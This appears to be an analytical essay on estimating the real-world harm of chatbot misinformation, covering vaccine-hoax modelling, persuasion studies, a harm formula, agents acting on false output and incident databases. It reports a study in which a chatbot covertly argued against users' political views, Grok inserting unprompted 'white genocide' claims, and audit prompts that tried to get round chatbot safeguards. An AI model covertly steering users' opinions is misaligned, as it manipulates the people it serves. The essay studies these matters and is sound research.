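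A survey had found that 7% of adults were reluctant to get a Covid-19 vaccine and another 7% refused. Among the reluctant, 34% agreed that Covid-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, as did 73% of the refusers. In the panel's "No Hoax" scenario, everyone who agreed accepts vaccination. About 2.35 million more people get vaccinated, hospital admissions fall by 13,000, deaths by 2,800, and hospital costs by 299 million Canadian dollars.

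The weakest assumption is that everyone who held the hoax belief would have accepted a vaccine without it. Many refusers had other reasons. In the same survey, 73% of refusers thought Covid-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, and 85% agreed that vaccines cause many problems that are covered up. At least 58% must therefore have held both beliefs, which is about four in five of those who held the hoax belief. The "No Hoax" scenario removes only that belief, so most of these refusers would have had to get vaccinated while still believing that vaccine problems were being covered up.

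Some people may also have decided against vaccination first and adopted the belief to justify it. The panel didn't estimate how many people held the belief because of misinformation they had encountered. Someone who had a mild infection in 2020 could have concluded on their own that the danger was exaggerated.

The panel reports that its results varied by roughly 10% in sensitivity tests. That variation is too small to reflect uncertainty about the main assumption, which is that all the hoax believers would otherwise have accepted vaccination. If only a third of them would have, the number of extra vaccinations would fall from 2.35 million to about 780,000.

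The deaths are harder to scale. As an upper bound, the panel ran another scenario in which everyone accepts vaccination. It adds 4.33 million vaccinations but prevents only 3,000 deaths. The earlier scenario prevents 93% as many deaths with just over half as many extra vaccinations. The panel explains that the timing of vaccination matters more than the final number, because older people in the scenarios get their doses before the autumn wave. That may be right, but it makes the death estimate depend heavily on how the simulation schedules doses and much less on how many people held the belief.

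The Council of Canadian Academies calls its cost estimate conservative, with some justification, because it leaves out doctors' fees, lost wages and long Covid. The simulation also leaves out the cases that extra vaccinations would have prevented by slowing the spread of the virus. But nobody has shown that these omissions are as large as the overstatement from assuming that every believer would otherwise have accepted vaccination. The figure of 2,800 is probably closer to an upper bound than a lower bound on what misinformation caused through this one belief.

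The panel worded its finding as what would have happened if the people who held the belief had got vaccinated as soon as they could. The Global News headline, *COVID misinformation led to at least 2,800 deaths in Canada* (2023), left out that condition.

*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* also converts vaccinations into deaths prevented, but the reader can follow every step. The campaign produced an estimated 104,036 first doses. An earlier study found that 124 full vaccinations prevented one death, so the campaign prevented about 839 deaths. The article says that treating every first dose as a full vaccination is "clearly a strong assumption" and warns that the intervals are wide. A reader who thinks only half of the first doses led to full vaccination can halve that estimate.

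### What an estimate must report

Anyone who publishes an estimate of this kind should state:

- the exact false claim, the population, the period, and what the chatbot is assumed to have done instead;
- whether the result counts beliefs, intentions or actions, and the evidence for any conversion between them;
- every value in the calculation, marked as measured, borrowed from another setting or assumed;
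- a range as well as a central figure, whether that figure is a median or a mean, and which errors the calculation treats as shared;
- the value that contributes most to the uncertainty, and the result if it is much higher or lower;
- how the calculation treats people whom another source would have convinced anyway;
- any comparison with recorded behaviour, including comparisons that went badly for the model.

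## How much weight AI misinformation should get among risks

Estimating the effect of one false answer can take months, and the result may still be as vague as "between 3 and 1,300 people". Governments and companies have to decide sooner than that how to divide their effort between chatbots' mistakes and other risks. Researchers disagree about how worried to be, partly because the two sides rely on evidence about different kinds of falsehood.

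### Why the concern may be exaggerated

In a 2023 essay, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about misinformation from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound, including chatbots) were overblown. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered much less in the 2024 elections than older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie.

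Simon and Altay mainly argue that mass persuasion is difficult whatever tools people use. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Many voters have long-standing party loyalties, so a more fluent falsehood is unlikely to change their vote, and it must first reach them among everything else they could be reading. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI is itself harmful, because it may lower trust in democracy and it distracts from threats such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of election officials.

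*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that people overestimate how much false content others see. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts were 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts. People who consume a lot of extreme content have usually looked for it, and often agreed with it beforehand.

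These are good reasons to distrust a count like "millions of views" without a denominator, but they apply only partly to chatbots. False stories on social media mostly reach people who like that kind of story, whereas a chatbot's wrong registration deadline reaches anyone who asks about registering, and those people want the truth and are about to act on it. The advertising experiments measured which candidate people chose, which can rest on lifelong loyalties that don't affect what people believe about a deadline. A wrong deadline can also keep people from voting, which is the kind of harm Simon and Altay want taken more seriously.

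Evidence from the 2026 midterms can support giving AI misinformation either more weight or less. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the election. It also cites an evaluation by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. But 8% of adults is about 21 million people. If each had asked one such question, between 1.1 and 1.7 million would have received an inaccurate answer.

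### Why low averages may mislead

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no influence on important political or behavioural outcomes. They argue that it is not rare under a reasonably inclusive definition. Tay and colleagues explain that some well-known estimates count only visits to websites that publish invented stories. Such estimates leave out facts selected to mislead and falsehoods that respectable news outlets repeat, and they would also leave out a chatbot's mistakes.

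A broader definition of misinformation makes it more common and makes it harder to blame falsehood for its effects. In Allen's Facebook study, unflagged articles lowered vaccination intentions far more than flagged ones, but many of the unflagged articles reported real events.

People who make the second claim often say that misinformation is only a symptom, because people believe false stories about vaccines when they already distrust institutions. Tay and colleagues reply that a symptom can have effects of its own. They compare misinformation to a match that starts a fire. The fire also needs oxygen, but oxygen is always there, so the match better explains the fire.

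Some evidence suggests that misinformation affects real behaviour. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a study of 166 countries in which a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a two-percentage-point drop in vaccination. Something else could have caused both changes. A quasi-experimental study from Italy, which is stronger evidence, found that media coverage of the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunisation. Both studies concern claims that people encountered repeatedly. CREST's *Psychological interventions to combat misinformation* says that a single exposure, an implausible claim or a trivial subject may have no effect on behaviour, but that small effects can matter at scale.

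The Italian result is consistent with campaign advertising's average effect of zero, because a belief about whether a vaccine is safe can settle a parent's decision, while a vote rarely depends on any one fact.

### More persuasive machines

Some researchers worry more about how fast AI is becoming more persuasive than about its effects today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. In one of the experiments it lists, AI systems shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points, compared with 9 points for human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements,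 though such advertisements achieve little.

The same *International AI Safety Report* finds "limited systematic evidence" that AI manipulation is widespread outside laboratories, or that it is effective there compared with human-made content. It notes that getting a message to people often costs more than producing it. It also cites an estimate that only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. We can infer little about chatbots from that estimate, because most of their answers stay in private conversations.

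The best field test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which appeared in November 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For one group, the chatbot began arguing against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

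Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. One reason for the gap is that basic income rarely came up in conversations with the covert chatbot. After five weeks, only a third of its users had had a conversation that mentioned it. The share reached 60% only after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service. If the chatbot had no effect on the other 40%, its average effect on users whose conversations mentioned basic income was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations. That is still only about a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so the covert remarks were also less persuasive when they did occur.

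This is a strong reason to discount laboratory results about companies secretly steering their users' politics. It is less reassuring about false answers, because the covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation, whereas someone who asks when registration closes can be misinformed by the very next reply.

### From "no effect was found" to "the effect is small"

Simon and Altay write that the "predicted outsized effects" of generative AI in 2024 did not happen. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* criticises the alarm before the 2024 election for resting on very little evidence. Later claims that the effects were small should meet the same standard. Finding no effect is evidence of a small effect only if the researchers would probably have detected a larger one.

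How much a null result should change our minds depends on the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size:

odds after = odds before × (1 − w) ÷ 0.95

A null result multiplies the odds that an effect of a given size exists by (1 − w)/0.95, where w is the study's power to detect that effect and 0.95 is the chance that a study finds no effect when none exists. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the effect exists. A null result from a study with 80% power lowers that probability to 17%, while one from a study with 10% power lowers it only to 49%.

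Few studies have much power to detect changes in behaviour. If half of people would take an action anyway, detecting a one-percentage-point change with 80% power takes about 39,000 people in each of two groups. Even the 76,977 people in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues would have been slightly too few.

In a field test, Velez and colleagues treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The covert chatbot moved that vote by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. This effect was not statistically significant, but the study could have reliably detected only effects of about 3.8 points or more. If ten million voters all used such a chatbot, the interval would run from a loss of 160,000 votes for the intended side to a gain of 370,000. The result is therefore compatible both with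 no effect and with an effect large enough to decide a close referendum.

Their three-question opinion scale is more precise. Its interval excludes an average shift of more than about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the average effect on that scale can fairly be called small.

Counting how many studies found an effect has the same weakness. The American Psychological Association's statement cites a review in which health misinformation worsened beliefs, attitudes or intentions in 49% of studies. The count would be the same whether misinformation had an effect in only about half of the situations tested, or always had one and the average study had about a 49% chance of detecting it.

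Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its view that concerns "may be somewhat exaggerated" on a trial that did not settle whether chatbots and search engines are equivalent. AISI acknowledges that the trial was limited in other ways, covering one country during one election, with a handful of models and short sessions. It also calls for vigilance because its other research suggests that models are becoming more persuasive.

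### Near-zero averages and serious harm

An average effect close to zero can mean that a falsehood hardly affects anyone, or that it seriously harms a few people among very many. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about replacing table salt, and ten of them spend three weeks in hospital, like the man who seasoned his food with sodium bromide. That is 210 days in total, or about 18 seconds for each person who asked. If the chatbot's good advice saves everyone else a minute, the average effect is a benefit.

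A randomised trial would almost certainly miss this harm. If there are ten cases per million people, researchers would need about 300,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

Both sides of the dispute accept that rare, serious harm matters. Budak and colleagues want platforms and researchers to focus on the heaviest consumers of false and extreme content, because they see the greatest risk there. Tay and colleagues write that harm to vulnerable people should be a concern even if overall consumption is low. But the people most at risk from chatbots may be harder to identify. A platform can recognise heavy consumers of extremist videos from their viewing history, whereas the victims of a chatbot's mistake may share only the question they asked.

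Averages can also hide differences between countries and languages. Budak and colleagues warn that most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that misleading content may do more damage where reliable news is scarce. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States. Chatbots may have a similar weakness, as Bode and Groome report that chatbots answered American election questions less accurately in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

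### Grounds for weighting a falsehood

It makes more sense to weight each falsehood by the harm it can do than to give "AI misinformation" a single weight. Four things should count: whether people can act on it, how severe and reversible the result is, whether another source would correct it in time, and how many people receive the same error. As a rough formula:

expected harm = N × a × (1 − c) × s

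The direct harm from an error can be estimated as N × a × (1 − c) × s, where N is the number of people who receive the error, a is the share of them who would act on it because they believed it, c is the share of those people whom another source corrects before any harm occurs, and s is the average harm to each of the rest. The factors multiply because a falsehood that nobody can act on does no direct harm, however many people hear it.

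The term s should reflect both how severe a harm is and whether it can be reversed. A false claim that wastes someone's afternoon does little lasting harm, but one that makes them miss a registration deadline can keep them from voting in that election. A correction counts only if it reaches the person before they act.

The formula understates the importance of identical errors. If 10,000 wrong answers each move one vote in a random direction, they mostly cancel out, and the typical net change is about √10,000, or 100 votes. If all 10,000 people receive the same error and it favours one candidate, the net change is 10,000 votes. Chatbots are unusually likely to produce identical errors because one system answers everybody. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball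 and sinus treatments. The company can also correct an identical error for everyone at once, so correcting such errors is a good use of limited effort.

Intent affects expected harm mainly through the other factors, so a lie should get little extra weight just for being deliberate. For example, a propagandist who sees a claim fail can reword it and try again, which increases N and lowers c. If a deliberate lie and an honest mistake would reach the same people and have the same results, preventing either is equally valuable, though only the liar deserves punishment.

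A more serious difficulty is that a huge value of s can overwhelm everything else. A false answer could conceivably start a war, and even a tiny probability of that would outweigh every recorded harm. For ordinary decisions, the value of a should therefore rest on some evidence that people act on such claims, even if only a single documented case. The formula also leaves out indirect damage, such as lost trust in election news, which needs a separate estimate.

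### Four falsehoods compared

The table applies the formula to four kinds of falsehood. All the numbers are assumed.

| Falsehood | People who receive it | Would act on it | Not corrected in time | People harmed | Harm to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A registration deadline one week too late | 20,000 | 10% | 50% | 1,000 | Cannot vote in that election |
| A false accusation against a candidate | 500,000 | 0.5% | 40% | 1,000 | Withholds a vote for a false reason |
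| A poisonous salt substitute | 200 | 5% | 80% | 8 | Three weeks in hospital |
| An invented tourist site | 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 250 | Loses half a day |

A wrong voter registration deadline deserves a high weight even though relatively few people receive it. Anyone who isn't yet registered can act on it just by waiting. The true date is on an official website, but someone who thinks they already know it has little reason to look. The mistake does much less harm in a state that allows registration on election day, because people can still correct it.

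A real case of such a false accusation occurred on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, when a probably AI-generated video accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which she links to Russia. She argues that chatbots can give such campaigns a credibility that no social media post could. That is plausible, but the episode doesn't show how much the AI tools added to the video's effect.

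Simon and Altay's argument applies well to this kind of claim. Most Texans had other reasons for their vote, and a candidate's own campaign has a strong incentive to rebut an accusation quickly, so the share who would act on the claim should be low. But a rebuttal comes too late for anyone who has already voted.

The first two rows show the same number of people harmed but different effects on the result. If 550 of the 1,000 people who missed the deadline would have voted for one candidate and 450 for the other, the margin changes by 100 votes. If the accusation makes 1,000 of a candidate's supporters stay home, the margin changes by 1,000, or by 2,000 if they vote for the opponent instead. Someone concerned with who wins should therefore give the accusation more weight, while anyone who cares more about each citizen's right to vote should worry more about the deadline.

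The dangerous health answer outweighs the invented tourist site, although it reaches far fewer people. Eight patients who each spend three weeks (42 half-days) in hospital lose 336 half-days in total, while the tourists lose 250. The patients also risk permanent injury or death. Health answers are harder to correct in time because many people try a remedy at home without telling anyone. A tourist can call the hotel before setting out, and a village that gets a few disappointed visitors can put up a notice.

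The subject of a falsehood is only a rough guide to its weight, because the order of these cases can change. If only 50 people received the poisonous advice, the patients would lose 84 half-days, and whether that was worse than the harm to the tourists would depend on how much weight the risk of death gets. An invented trail in a dangerous mountain range would be much worse than invented hot springs.

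### Agents that act on false output

A person who reads a false answer may doubt it or lose interest. Suppose 5% of readers come to believe a false instruction and 10% of those believers follow it. Then one false instruction in 200 leads to an action. A software agent with permission to act may follow nearly all the false instructions it generates. An agent that gets 0.1% of its instructions wrong would cause about as many mistaken actions as a chatbot that gives people wrong instructions 20% of the time.

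The agents that apparently ran the react-codeshift command did so without any person having to believe something false, and they did no damage because the package was empty. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that agents can also buy products and deal with third parties. Some of their mistakes will be hard for the user to notice. If someone asks an agent to set a reminder before the registration deadline and it puts the wrong date in their calendar, they may never see the date stated as a claim they could check.

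People are a limited safeguard, since the participants Yazan and colleagues observed checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. A well-designed agent could look up every deadline on an official website, which few people would bother to do. The danger is greatest when an agent relies on its own earlier output or on a copy of the same error, and when the action is irreversible. For such actions, c in the formula is close to zero because the agent may finish within seconds. Requiring a check against an independent source, or a short delay before an irreversible step, would restore some of the chance to correct the error.

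Estimates for AI agents should start from the number of actions the agents take, not the number of people who see an answer. Otherwise, the records could show a serious agent failure as an incident in which nobody saw or believed a false claim.

### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, and policymakers may use these collections to judge which risks deserve attention. The OECD entry on Jurilovca classifies the affair as an AI incident with economic or property harm, and notes that the harm was not physical or severe. That classification is reasonable, but the entry's summary opens with "thousands of tourists", probably several times the true number, and leaves out the travel agencies. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views, but people can easily quote the number without that warning.

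The entry has categories for the industry, the affected groups, the type of harm and the AI's task, but not for how many people received the false answer, believed it because of the chatbot, or travelled as a result.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) covers the invented hot springs at Weldborough. Software classified the cause as AI, the harm as unintentional, and the timing as after the system's release. The entry lists the hotel, its owner, the tourists and "epistemic integrity" among those harmed, but gives no numbers. The official incident date is 21 January 2026, when the first known report appeared, although an editor's note puts the incident in July 2025. A researcher who used the official date to look for a rise in visitors would be about six months late.

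The database also shows how many news reports it holds for each incident. It has one for Weldborough, where tourists were arriving every day, and ten for an elderly Malaysian couple who travelled to a cable car that existed only in a video. The number of reports depends on how much a story interested journalists, so it shouldn't be used to measure harm.

Separate fields for exposure, belief and action would make the gaps visible. Using what is known about five cases, the records might look like this:

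| Case | Received the false answer | Believed it because of the answer | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's ballot deadlines | "Millions", with no source given | Unknown | Requests to check the claim; no known lost votes |
| Jurilovca festival | Unknown | Unknown | An unknown share of several hundred visitors |
| Weldborough hot springs | Unknown | Unknown | Two or three visitors and about five calls a day |
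| Soundslice | Unknown | At least those who acted | Roughly 60 to 240 people |
| Bromide poisoning | At least one | Probably one | One, with three weeks in hospital |

Grok's list ranks first among these cases by reported exposure, but the bromide case ranks first by recorded harm to a single person, even though it would add very little to a count of exposures. No case in the table has reliable numbers for all three stages on a scale that would let us calculate a rate. Companies and regulators could use a database with a field for each stage to see which missing numbers to look for, such as how many users received the instruction about Soundslice.

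Editors who depend on news reports would have to leave many fields blank. A blank must not count as zero, or the least investigated incidents would appear the least harmful. Each number should also have a source and a range. A separate field should record what else could have caused the action, such as the travel agencies in the Jurilovca case.

Audits of chatbots have the opposite gap, because they measure the answers but not how people respond to them. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports on tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard found false information in 35% of chatbots' answers to prompts on news topics, up from 18% a year earlier, partly because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Some of the prompts took a false claim for granted or tried to get round the chatbots' safeguards, so 35% is not the rate that ordinary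 users encounter.

### What risk rankings measure

The best-known ranking comes from the World Economic Forum, which asks prominent people in politics, business and the media about global risks. According to the Cato Institute's *Misleading panic over misinformation*, the 2024 edition ranked AI-powered misinformation as the top threat for the next two years, ahead of war and extreme weather. Simon and Altay note that the 2024 and 2025 lists had one entry for misinformation and disinformation and another for the adverse outcomes of AI. A high rank for misinformation therefore doesn't show how much of the danger respondents attributed to AI.

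Such rankings are evidence of what influential people fear. In an eight-country survey that Simon and Altay cite, 84% of respondents were also concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. This concern may be worth knowing about, since fear can affect trust in elections, but it isn't an estimate of harm.

Rankings also compare risks of different types. A war does damage directly, while misinformation usually does it by making other harms more likely, such as an epidemic or political violence. If a false claim leads people to refuse a vaccine and some of them die, readers can't tell from the ranking whether those deaths count under misinformation, infectious disease, or both.

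Respondents would have to be more specific if they were asked about exposure, belief and action separately. They could estimate how many people will miss a vote or take a dangerous substance in the next two years because of a chatbot's false answer, rather than rate misinformation as a whole. Their estimates might still be poor, but someone could later compare them with what happened.
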